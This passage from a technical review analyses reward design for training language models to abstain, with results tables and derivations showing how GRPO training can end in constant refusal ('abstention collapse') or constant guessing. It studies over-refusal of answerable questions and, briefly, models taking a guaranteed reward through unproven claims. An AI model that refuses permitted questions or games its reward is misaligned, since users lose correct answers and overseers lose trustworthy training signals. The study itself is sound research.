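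- Reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF) trains the model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge.

The table gives Llama's results as percentages, averaged over the four benchmarks. Abstentions account for nearly all the remainder.

| Method | Correct, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Correct, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 32.1 | 53.1 | 37.7 | 54.1 |
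| SFT | 24.8 | 75.2 | 41.1 | 58.9 |
| RFT | 31.7 | 56.8 | 37.7 | 53.5 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 48.8 |
| RLHF | 20.7 | 57.8 | 42.9 | 49.6 |
| RLKF | 24.9 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 35.4 |
| Binary reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
| Ternary reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 44.4 | 18.8 |

The ternary reward gave the fewest wrong answers in both settings. With documents, it also gave more correct answers than every method except the binary reward. For Qwen with documents, it again gave the fewest wrong answers (14.6 per cent), but it got only 37.6 per cent right, less than every other method except RLKF. For Qwen without documents, R-Tuning gave slightly fewer wrong answers than the ternary reward (11.3 against 12.9 per cent), but only about half as many correct ones.

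The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. These are the results for Llama with documents under the two rewards:

| Benchmark | Correct, binary | Correct, ternary | Wrong, binary | Wrong, ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 60.3 | 56.6 | 39.5 | 19.4 |
| Natural Questions | 59.5 | 53.7 | 40.5 | 24.9 |
| HotpotQA | 62.9 | 52.3 | 37.0 | 14.9 |
| MuSiQue | 26.1 | 15.0 | 73.7 | 15.9 |

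On CRAG, the ternary reward removed about half the wrong answers and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Accuracy fell most on MuSiQue, by 11.1 points, or more than two-fifths of the correct answers. On both CRAG and MuSiQue, the ternary reward avoided about five wrong answers for each correct answer lost, but on HotpotQA it avoided only two. So on HotpotQA, a user should prefer the binary model if avoiding a wrong answer matters less than half as much to them as getting a correct one.

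Wei and colleagues rank methods by a "truthfulness" score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. This is the average ternary reward on a scale of 100, so the score favours the model trained to maximize it. On MuSiQue, the ternary model scored −0.9, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by refusing every question. It attempted only 31 per cent of the questions and got slightly fewer than half of those right. The trained Qwen model and a trained 70-billion-parameter Llama model also scored just below zero, while GPT-5, a leading commercial model of 2025, scored 2.9 without this training. The training questions came only from CRAG, which may explain part of the weakness on longer chains.

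Larger models gained less from training. On CRAG with documents, the score rose by 25.5 points for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 10.9 for a Qwen model with 32 billion and 8.5 for the Llama model with 70 billion. The larger models made fewer errors before training, so they had less room to improve. The published results do not show how much a leading model of 2026 would gain.

The rewards also depend on the grader. When the researchers replaced the 70-billion-parameter judge with simple matching rules during training, the Llama model abstained on almost everything. A likely reason is that strict rules reject correct answers that use different wording. If a grader wrongly rejects a share $m$ of correct answers, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns credit only with probability $p(1-m)$. The break-even value of $p$ then rises from 0.5 to $0.5/(1-m)$. At $m = 0.5$ it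 reaches 1, so abstaining has at least as high an expected reward as answering on every question.

### Changing the abstention reward

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the abstention reward more widely. They trained Granite 3.3 (2 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion) on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. Answers and abstentions could both earn a further reward for the right format, so that reward does not affect the threshold.

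Wei and colleagues tried three abstention rewards on CRAG without changing the payoffs for correct and wrong answers. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Abstention reward | Break-even probability | Llama 8B, CRAG | Granite 2B, medical | Qwen 4B, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 / 26.9 / 15.4 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
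| −0.25 | 0.375 | not tested | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6 / 19.4 / 24.0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | not tested | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 / 15.8 / 33.7 | not tested | not tested |

All three models abstained more as the reward for doing so rose. The formula also explains why neither medical model abstained at all when the reward was −0.5. At that reward the break-even probability is 0.25, which is the chance of picking the right option out of four at random, so abstaining never has a higher expected reward than a blind guess.

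The two medical models then diverged sharply, probably because they differed in accuracy. Before training, Granite answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly and Qwen 68 per cent. If a model cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, its best policy is to answer everything when its overall accuracy is above the threshold and refuse everything when it is below. By that rule, Granite should refuse every question at both the 50 and 65 per cent thresholds. It refused 78 per cent at the first and 100 per cent at the second. Qwen's accuracy was above both thresholds, and it continued to answer more than half the questions.

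Jha and colleagues conclude that abstention rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 reduce errors on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. Their Granite results contradict this, since accuracy fell to 15 per cent and then to zero within that range. They tested on only about 100 questions, so most of these percentages have a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. The large changes are still convincing, but a gap such as 60.6 against 60.0 per cent is too small to show a real difference.

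On CRAG, Wei and colleagues found that an abstention reward of 0 worked best, but their score treats one wrong answer as cancelling one correct answer. If a wrong answer instead cancels three correct ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.75, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores 3.1 points and the model trained with 0 scores −1.6. If a wrong answer cancels only a third of a correct one, the model trained with −0.5 should score highest, but it scores 48.7 and the model trained with 0 scores 50.1.

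The same rewards can also lead to very different behaviour depending on how training starts. On open-ended maths problems, Granite abstained on 0.03 per cent of questions before reinforcement learning, and never abstained after training with an abstention reward of −0.25. When Jha and colleagues first used supervised training to teach it to write "I don't know" on questions it had got wrong, it abstained on 81 per cent of questions after training with the same reward. The break-even formula describes the best policy under a reward, but training can fail to reach it.

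### When the reward depends on whether the question is answerable

If unanswerable questions are labeled, the designer can treat refusal as correct on those questions and as an error on the rest. Shi and colleagues did this when they added unanswerable problems to their training set. The model earned 1 for refusing an unanswerable problem or solving an answerable one, and 0 otherwise. If the model could always tell the two kinds apart, it would have no reason to refuse an answerable problem, but early in training it may not be able to.

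The following derivation is the author's own. Let $u$ be the share of unanswerable questions and $a$ the model's accuracy on the rest. A model that cannot tell the two kinds apart has to treat them alike. If it always refuses, it earns $u$ per question on average. If it always answers, it earns $(1-u)a$. Always refusing pays more when

$$u > (1-u)\,a, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad a < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

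A model that refuses questions at random gets a reward between those for always refusing and always answering, so random refusal is never the best policy. Suppose a training set contains each question three times: with the gold documents alone, with distractors added, and with the evidence missing. Then $u = 1/3$ and the bound on $a$ is 50 per cent, so any model with lower accuracy gets more reward by always refusing than by always answering. At $u = 0.1$ the bound is 11 per cent. At $u = 0.5$ it is 100 per cent, so every model that makes mistakes gets more reward by always refusing.

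Shi and colleagues varied the share of unanswerable problems in training from 1 to 50 per cent. At 10 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems, up from 8 per cent when trained without any. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 85 per cent on a set of school maths problems and did not change on a harder set of 500. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely learned to refuse at 10 per cent and needed 30 per cent. At 50 per cent, average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55 to 45 per cent for the Qwen2.5-7B base model and from 36 to 25 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model refused everything, so both must have learned to distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems to some extent.

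They also report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after training only on maths, refused 99 per cent of unanswerable factual questions. They take this as evidence that the model had learned the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were maths problems, so the model may refuse nearly every factual question, answerable or not.

A penalty for wrongful refusal makes constant refusal less attractive. If refusing an answerable question costs $w$, always refusing earns $u - (1-u)w$, and it pays more than always answering only when

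$$a + w < \frac{u}{1-u}$$

If at most half the questions are unanswerable, a penalty of 1 is therefore enough to make constant refusal a losing policy, no matter how inaccurate the model is.

Liang and colleagues tested such a penalty on a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters. After supervised training on worked examples, they trained it with GRPO on maths problems, about 30 per cent of them unanswerable. On an answerable problem, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, while a refusal earned 0, −0.5 or −1, depending on the run. On an unanswerable problem, a refusal earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if a second model judged that the explanation matched the reference account of what was wrong or missing. They then tested the model on about 2,900 questions from several fields, with the following results in per cent.

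| Model | Correct on answerable | Wrongful refusals | Refusals on unanswerable | Refusals with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| No penalty | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 50.4 |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

Without a penalty, the model refused more than a third of the questions it should have answered. A penalty of 0.5 recovered 11 points of accuracy but reduced justified refusals by 18.5 points. With the larger penalty, justified refusals rose by about 4 points and wrongful ones fell slightly, even though a larger penalty should discourage refusal further. The payoffs alone don't predict this result, which may reflect variation between training runs.

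Even with the heaviest penalty, training on unanswerable problems substantially reduced accuracy on answerable ones. When Liang and colleagues removed the unanswerable problems from training, the model got 67.5 per cent of answerable questions right, about 10 points more than their full version, and wrongly refused only 0.5 per cent. But it also refused only 4.4 per cent of the unanswerable questions, much like the models Shi and colleagues trained only on solvable problems.

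Rewarding the model for explaining what is missing gives it a reason to tell the cases apart. A model that refuses everything without working out what is wrong with each question would usually earn 0.3 for an unanswerable question instead of 1. If 30 per cent of questions were unanswerable and there were no penalty, refusing every question would earn more than answering every question only for a model with accuracy below about 13 per cent. If every refusal of an unanswerable question earned the full point, that threshold would be 43 per cent.

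The explanation reward had a modest effect. Removing it lowered the share of unanswerable questions with a correct explanation from 55.1 to 50.2 per cent, and justified refusals from 68.1 to 64.5 per cent. Wrongful refusals also fell, from 20.4 to 17.2 per cent, so the reward may have worked partly by making the model refuse more often in general. The supervised examples mattered far more for the explanations. Without them, the model still refused 65.1 per cent of unanswerable questions, but it gave a correct explanation for only 8.5 per cent.

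## Why training can end in constant refusal or constant guessing

The break-even formula gives the best policy under a reward, but GRPO updates the model from small groups of samples and can end far from that policy. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer multi-hop questions by searching Wikipedia over several rounds. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.05, so the break-even probability was 5 per cent. With no reward for abstaining, the same model learned to answer 49 per cent of test questions correctly, so under the 0.05 reward, answering everything would have earned about ten times as much as refusing everything. Yet the model trained with that reward refused 99.9 per cent of the questions and got none right.

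### What happens in a group of eight

Much of the explanation lies in the step where GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group contains seven wrong answers and one abstention. A wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns some small positive amount $r$. The mean is $r/8$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{7}\,r/8$, so the abstention's advantage is

$$\frac{r - r/8}{\sqrt{7}\,r/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

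The size of the reward cancels out, so a lone abstention among seven wrong answers gets the same advantage whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5. A lone correct answer in its place would get that advantage too.

When the group also contains a correct answer, the payoffs matter again. The table gives the advantages for two kinds of group.

| Group | Payoffs (correct, abstain, wrong) | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
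|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | any that pay abstention more than a wrong answer | none | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 6 wrong | 1, 0, −1 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 1 correct, 1 abstention, 6 wrong | 1, 0.05, 0 | +2.64 | −0.25 | −0.40 |

The ternary reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. An abstention therefore has a negative advantage only when the group's mean reward is positive, which requires more correct answers than wrong ones. Wei and colleagues' label "anti-abstention groups" fits only such groups, so it does not fit a group with one correct answer and six wrong ones.

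The two kinds of group can be combined into an average. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, and a group holds seven answers and one abstention. If $A_k$ is the abstention's advantage when $k$ of the seven answers are correct, its average advantage is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{7-k} A_k$$

With payoffs of 1, 0.05 and 0, this sum is positive for any $p$ below about 24 per cent. In groups of 16, the size Zhang and colleagues used, the limit is about 16 per cent. Both limits are well above the 5 per cent that the payoffs imply. If the algorithm subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, the average is $\tfrac{7}{8}(0.05 - p)$, which changes sign at exactly 5 per cent.

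The distortion works in both directions. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and any value between them for abstaining, the threshold for a lone abstention in a group of eight lies between 22 and 78 per cent. A designer therefore cannot set a threshold of 5 or 95 per cent with these rewards while the algorithm divides by the standard deviation.

### Abstention collapse

The limit also moves as abstentions become more common. In the reverse case, with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the payoffs. Answering therefore has a positive average advantage only if $p$ is above 50 per cent. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) credit this result to Che and colleagues (2026).

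With a reward of 0.05 in groups of 16, the limit starts at about 16 per cent and rises towards 50 per cent. As it rises, more questions fall below it and the model abstains more often. A model whose accuracy would reach only 49 per cent is unlikely to start answering again. This probably explains much of the 99.9 per cent refusal rate, although Zhang and colleagues also describe rewards for citing the right documents, which the calculation leaves out.

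The last stage, called abstention collapse, is permanent because once every response in every group is an abstention, the model has nothing left to learn from.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also observed the collapse with the ternary reward when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions without documents. With batches of 64, abstention rose rapidly to 100 per cent. Accuracy also dropped early in training with batches of 128 and 256, though less severely. They classified sampled groups from Llama and Qwen models by their contents. Among the groups relevant to abstention, the most common kind contained only wrong answers and abstentions, and in such groups abstaining always has a positive advantage. Wei and colleagues used the same reward and the same Llama model without a collapse, so the reward values alone do not determine the outcome.

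Starting from a more accurate model makes constant refusal less likely. Zhang and colleagues first trained their model to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a larger model, which gave it an accuracy of 53 per cent before reinforcement learning began. With this warm start, an abstention reward of 0.2 led to a refusal rate of 24 per cent, and a reward of 0.8 to only 44 per cent. Without the warm start, a reward of 0.2 led to 92 per cent refusals and no correct answers. A model that is often right produces fewer groups without a correct answer, so abstention is less often the best-rewarded response in a group.

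### When the model never samples an abstention

The opposite failure is constant guessing, which persists when abstentions are too rare for GRPO to reinforce. If the model abstains with probability $a$, a group of eight contains at least one abstention with probability $1-(1-a)^8$. Jha and colleagues' Granite model started with an abstention rate of 0.03 per cent on maths problems, at which about one group in 420 would contain an abstention.

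Gao and colleagues deliberately trained Llama with an accuracy-only reward until it no longer abstained. They then switched to a reward that gave 1 for abstaining whenever no response in the group was correct. The model still never abstained, and it got 44.5 per cent of the questions wrong.

The warm start that protects against constant refusal can make this problem worse. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added unanswerable questions to the training set, up to 30 per cent of it. At 30 per cent, the model without a warm start refused 52 per cent of ordinary test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47 to 31 per cent. The warm-started model refused only 1.8 per cent. The 5,000 examples used for its warm start all ended in an answer, so it was unlikely to abstain at the start of reinforcement learning.

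A model therefore needs to produce both correct answers and abstentions early in training. Three methods from 2026 try to keep the model producing both by varying the reward for abstention across groups or questions.

### KARL: abstention pays only when no response is correct

KARL, the method of Gao and colleagues, assumes the model can answer a question if at least one response in the group is correct. In that case, a correct answer earns 1, while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If no response is correct, an abstention earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. Unlike a fixed list of "unknown" questions, this assessment changes as the model improves.

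This rule contains a hidden break-even point. Suppose the other seven responses in a group of eight are all answers. An abstention earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, so abstaining has the higher expected reward when

$$(1-p)^7 > p$$

which holds for $p$ below about 20 per cent. In groups of 16 the figure is 13 per cent. The designer never chooses this threshold directly. It also depends on how many of the other responses are answers, because only an answer can show that the question is within reach. With three other answers the break-even point is about 32 per cent, and with one it is 50.

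For this reason the reward can still make a model too cautious if used from the start, so KARL trains in two stages. In the first stage, a random half of the questions use an accuracy-only reward, under which groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions have no effect. The other half use the KARL reward, which keeps some abstentions in the samples. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward. The table gives results for Llama on Natural Questions, in per cent.

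| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| Accuracy-only reward | 56.3 | 0 | 43.7 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 |
| KARL reward from the start | 36.0 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| First stage of KARL only | 50.6 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| Both stages of KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 |

Compared with stopping after the first stage, Gao and colleagues' second stage reduces correct answers by 7.9 points and wrong answers by 14.7 points. It avoids fewer than two errors for each correct answer lost, although they describe it as turning wrong answers into abstentions "without sacrificing accuracy". The full method still beats the untrained model by 4 points.

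Compared with the ternary reward, KARL answered 13 per cent more of the questions and got 60 per cent of these extra answers right. This is a gain if one wrong answer cancels out one correct answer. For Qwen2.5 7B, only 43 per cent of the extra answers were right, so the ternary reward did better by the same measure. KARL reliably leads to more answers than the ternary reward, but whether that is an improvement depends on the model and on how serious an error is.

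### AWA-RL: a reward for each question and a penalty for each batch

Zhang and colleagues call their own method AWA-RL. Before training for abstention, they measure how often an existing model that does not abstain answers each training question correctly. They use this success rate $p_0$, with a floor of 0.05, to set the abstention reward for that question:

$$r = \left(1 - p_0^{\,\gamma}\right) - P$$

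A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The exponent $\gamma$, called the "courage" factor, runs from 0 to 1, and a smaller value makes abstaining less attractive. For a question with a success rate of 20 per cent, the first term is 0.80 at $\gamma = 1$ and 0.28 at $\gamma = 0.2$. The second term, $P$, is a penalty that depends on how often the model refuses across the batch.

If we ignore $P$, the break-even probability is $1 - p_0^{\,\gamma}$. If the model's chance of being right is still $p_0$, answering is better when $p_0 + p_0^{\,\gamma} > 1$, which at $\gamma = 0.2$ means a success rate above about 0.25. Zhang and colleagues reason as if the average reward for an attempt were $p_0^{\,\gamma}$, which would put the break-even point at 0.03, but the average reward is the model's actual success rate.

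A fixed abstention reward of 0.25 would set the same break-even point, but AWA-RL differs in how strongly it rewards the better choice. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the reward for abstaining is 0.02 on a question the model gets right 90 per cent of the time, and 0.45 on one it gets right 5 per cent of the time.

These differences do not matter in a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, where any positive reward gives +2.65. The batch penalty does matter there, because it can make the abstention reward negative. Let $R$ be the first term of the formula, $m$ the refusal rate expected from the success rates (the batch average of $1 - p_0^{\,\gamma}$) and $\hat{m}$ the actual rate. When the model refuses more than expected,

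$$r = R - \frac{\hat{m} - m}{1 - m}\,(R + 1)$$

so the reward falls from $R$ to −1 as refusals approach 100 per cent. When the model refuses less than expected, a matching formula raises the reward towards 1.

For the question with a 20 per cent success rate, if the expected refusal rate is 25 per cent, the reward for abstaining falls to zero when refusals reach about 41 per cent of the batch. Above that, an abstention scores worse than a wrong answer, and its advantage in the seven-to-one group switches from +2.65 to −2.65. The penalty therefore acts as a soft quota on refusals. Zhang and colleagues smooth the refusal rate over recent steps and adjust the penalty in jumps, so that it does not react to chance variation between batches.

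The table shows their results without a warm start, averaged over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The values in the break-even column hold if success rates have not changed since the initial measurement and no penalty applies.

| $\gamma$ | Break-even | Correct (%) | Refused (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 32.2 | 36.0 | 31.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 38.1 | 39.5 | 22.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 44.1 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
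| 0.2 | 0.25 | 45.9 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| 0.125 | 0.19 | 48.7 | 10.4 | 40.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 49.3 | 1.7 | 49.0 |

No run collapsed, although a fixed reward of 0.05 had made the same model collapse. At $\gamma = 0.2$, the model gave 19.5 points fewer wrong answers than at $\gamma = 0$ and only 3.4 points fewer correct ones. At $\gamma = 1$, it gave more wrong answers and fewer correct ones than at 0.2, probably because a model that refuses too early gets too little practice at searching. None of these runs uses the per-question reward without the batch penalty, so they do not show which of the two prevents the collapse, though the group arithmetic suggests it is the penalty.

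### TIAR: changing the advantage instead of the reward

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, also make abstention worth more on hard questions. They estimate difficulty within each group as $\hat{p}$, the share of attempted answers that are correct. With 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, they argue that abstaining should be worth the loss it avoids minus the gain it gives up:

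$$(1-\hat{p}) - \hat{p} = 1 - 2\hat{p}$$

This ranges from 1, when every attempt fails, to −1, when every attempt succeeds.

Putting this value into the reward also lowers the advantage of correct answers, because a higher reward for abstaining raises the group's mean. In the group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, $\hat{p}$ is 1/7 and abstaining would earn 0.71. The correct answer's advantage then falls from 2.33 to 1.90, on a question where correct answers are rare. When Pan and colleagues tried this version, accuracy was 0.76 points lower than with the ternary reward.

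TIAR avoids the side effect by keeping the ternary reward, calculating the advantages as usual, and then adding $\lambda(1 - 2\hat{p})$ to the advantage of each abstention. The main experiments use $\lambda = 1$. In the example, the abstention's advantage rises from 0.90 to 1.61, and the correct answer's advantage stays at 2.33.

The break-even point stays at $\hat{p} = 0.5$, as with the ternary reward, because answering earns $2\hat{p} - 1$ on average, which is less than $1 - 2\hat{p}$ only when $\hat{p}$ is below 0.5. The adjustment also has the same sign as the abstention's original advantage in every group, so it strengthens each push toward or away from abstaining. In the seven-to-one group, the abstention's advantage grows from 2.65 to 3.65. TIAR therefore does not protect a weak model from collapse and may bring it on sooner.

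TIAR's measured advantage over the ternary reward is small. Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 656 CRAG questions and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of 31 test sets for abstention. They used an F1 score that combines the share of a model's refusals that were justified with the share of unanswerable questions it refused. TIAR had the higher F1 on 17 of the 31 test sets. If the two rewards were equally likely to win on each test set, TIAR would still win at least 17 more than a third of the time. Accuracy hardly changed. Both F1 and accuracy collapsed when $\lambda$ was 0.3, although values of 0, 0.5 and 1 all worked. Since each result comes from a single training run, this pattern probably reflects variation between runs.

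### Paying abstention as much as a correct answer

The Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, introduced in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), seems certain to cause collapse into constant refusal. A second model compares each response with retrieved documents, and the reward is 1 if it finds nothing false in the response and 0 otherwise. "I don't know" contains no false claim, so it scores as well as a correct answer. The break-even probability is therefore 1, and without some other restraint the best policy is to refuse every question that the model is not certain to get right.

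The KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting point, supplies the restraint. Suppose the starting model attempts a question with probability $q$, and the trained model may change only how often it attempts it, to $x$. It maximizes its average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model. The best $x$ then satisfies

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{q}{1-q}\; e^{-(1-p)/\beta}$$

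The penalized policy abstains more often as an answer becomes less likely to be right. If the starting model attempts 90 per cent of questions and $\beta = 0.1$, the penalized policy should attempt 77 per cent of the time when $p$ is 0.9, but only 6 per cent of the time when $p$ is 0.5. At $p = 0.78$, it is equally likely to attempt or abstain.

At $\beta = 0.01$ that point rises to 0.98, and without the penalty it is 1. So under this reward, how cautious the model becomes depends on the strength of the penalty and on the starting model's behavior. The figures would differ in GRPO, which rescales the rewards before weighing them against the penalty.

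A weak KL penalty does not prevent collapse under other rewards. Bottman and Oblomkov kept a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, and their model still came to refuse almost everything when the penalty for wrong answers was large enough. Zhang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, so nothing pulled their collapsing models back towards the starting model.

### A race between better answers and more refusals

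So far the chance of a correct answer has been treated as fixed, but training can raise it. Bottman and Oblomkov study what follows from this. In their general setting, a model can take a certain payoff $b$ or make an attempt that pays $r$ with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing. They subtract the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so in every mixed group the average push favours the attempt when

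$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

For abstention, suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to each reward gives $r = 1 + \lambda$ and $b = \lambda$, so the condition becomes $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the familiar break-even formula. They predict that the value of $p$ before training largely determines whether a run ends in constant refusal or constant guessing.

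They tested this on grade-school maths problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which correctly solved 70 per cent of the training problems it answered. The critical penalty is therefore $0.70/0.30$, or about 2.3. They trained six models for 100 steps each, with penalties above and below this value.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even probability | Test problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 99% and 97% (two runs) |
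| 1.9 | 0.65 | 97% |
| 2.9 | 0.75 | 94% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 1% or less (two runs) |

In the run with a penalty of 2.9, the model should have drifted towards refusing at 70 per cent accuracy. But within 40 steps, its accuracy on the problems it attempted passed 75 per cent, and answering became worthwhile again. With a penalty of 9.4, the model needed 90 per cent accuracy for answering to be worthwhile, but it reached only 80 and 77 per cent in the two runs before it stopped answering. It ended up refusing even the problems it had solved in all eight samples before training, although the best policy would have been to answer at least those.

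Bottman and Oblomkov call this competition a race, because the result depends on whether refusals replace answers faster than practice improves the remaining ones. They ran a control on a logic task, but not on the maths problems. In the logic task, a 3-billion-parameter model decides whether a statement follows from a set of rules. The model could get a guaranteed reward by claiming without proof that the statement followed. It could get a larger reward by showing that the statement did not follow, but only if a program accepted the demonstration.

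In the control runs, these attempts were rewarded at random, at the model's initial success rate, so improving did not increase the reward. With $pr/b$ at 0.95, just below the threshold, all four normal runs fell and then recovered, while all four control runs collapsed. Both kinds of run had the same average reward at the start, so the difference must come from the reward for improvement.

The maths problems all had answers. A training set that includes unanswerable questions adds another pressure, because each justified refusal that the model learns also makes it more likely to refuse answerable questions. Bottman and Oblomkov measured a pressure of this kind on a code task, where half the programs had a bug. The verdict "correct" always earned a small payoff, and "buggy" earned a larger one only with an input that exposed the bug. "Correct" thus played the part of abstention, since it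 was safe everywhere and right half the time. The condition for attempts to become more common is then

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate, weighted towards the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ is the pull from the programs without bugs. For both models tested, $\kappa$ started close to 1, so the average reward for an attempt had to be about twice that for the safe verdict. $\kappa$ shrinks as the model learns to judge the correct programs consistently.

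With $pr/b$ at 1.25, one model's detection of buggy programs fell from 66 per cent to zero within 30 steps, then recovered to 39 per cent by step 100. If document question answering behaves the same way, a surge of refusals early in training may be temporary. Rewarding attempts too heavily caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, both models called about half of the correct programs buggy, which corresponds to guessing on questions that have no answer.

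The race suggests a schedule that Bottman and Oblomkov call "generous, then cut". Training begins with payoffs that clearly favour attempts, so that the success rate rises. It switches to the designer's target payoffs once the improved model satisfies $pr/b > 1$ under them. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on the logic task. In three runs that used the target payoffs from the start, the share of honest answers fell to between 4 and 15 per cent and ended between 20 and 47 per cent. A model that had first trained under generous payoffs stayed at 67 per cent or above in all three runs.

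They did not try the schedule on abstention, but their maths runs suggest how it would work. With a penalty of 0.6, accuracy on attempted problems rose to 79 per cent within 60 steps, enough to support a penalty of up to about 3.8. The first phase would have to stop before abstention disappeared, since a model that never abstains cannot learn to abstain more when the penalty rises. The light-penalty runs still refused 1 and 3 per cent of test problems, so roughly 8 and 22 per cent of groups of eight would contain at least one abstention.

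## Rewarding the use of evidence from several documents

Most of the rewards so far depend only on whether the model answered and whether its answer was right. But a model can answer correctly without using its documents properly. On the question about Andrew Wood's earlier band, this could happen in three ways:

- The model remembers "Malfunkshun" from training and ignores both gold paragraphs.
- It guesses from the "Return to Olympus" paragraph alone and never checks who died before "Apple" came out.
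- It makes a mistake, such as naming the wrong band member as the one who died, and still ends with "Malfunkshun".

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these "right-answer-wrong-reason" failures in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* The answer to this question is still correct, but the same habits cause errors on other questions. For example, the one-paragraph shortcut fails if a distractor describes another musician who joined the band.

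Suppose that in a group of eight responses, two combine both paragraphs correctly, two reach the right answer by a shortcut and four are wrong. An outcome reward of 1 or 0 gives all four correct responses an advantage of 1, so GRPO reinforces the shortcut as much as the careful reading. An evidence reward is meant to favor careful reading by rewarding the model for selecting, quoting or using the documents that support the answer. If the two careful responses earn an extra point, their advantage rises to 1.51 and the advantage of the shortcut responses falls to 0.30.

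### Rewarding relevant reasoning

Rajapakse and de Rijke's method, RSRR ("reward shaping for refusal and reasoning"), trains Llama 3.2 3B to write its reasoning and then its answer. The reward has five parts in addition to the KL penalty on each token.

| Part | What it depends on | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the answer matches the reference, which is NO-RES for unanswerable questions | $+\varphi$ or $-\varphi$, with $\varphi$ rising from 3 to 7 |
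| Relevance | How relevant the reasoning is to the question, compared with the most relevant document | The difference between two scores |
| Fluency | A general-purpose reward model's rating of the response | 0.8 times the rating |
| Format | Whether the response uses the required tags | +1 or −1 |
| Ending | Whether the response finishes properly | −2 if it does not |

(Their equations apply the fluency weight twice, which would make it 0.64.)

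The relevance part is the evidence reward. For a question $q$, reasoning $r$ and documents $d$, it is

$$R_{\text{rel}} = \mathrm{Rel}(q, r) - \max_{d}\, \mathrm{Rel}(q, d)$$

where $\mathrm{Rel}$ is a score from RankLLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model that ranks search results. Suppose RankLLaMA gives the Mother Love Bone paragraph 4.0, the "Return to Olympus" paragraph 3.1 and every distractor less. Reasoning that finds Wood in one paragraph and his band in the other might score 5.2, which earns 1.2. Reasoning that only paraphrases the first paragraph might score 3.6, which earns −0.4. The idea is that no single document answers a multi-hop question, so reasoning that joins two documents should be more relevant than either.

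The correctness reward starts at 3, rises steadily from update 100 to update 800, then stays at 7 for the rest of the roughly 2,090 updates. A right answer earns 6 points more than a wrong one at first and 14 points more later, so the 1.6-point difference between the two explanations above shrinks from about a quarter of that gap to about a ninth. Rajapakse and de Rijke want the model to explore early and be correct later. They report no run with a constant $\varphi$, so the effect of the schedule is unknown.

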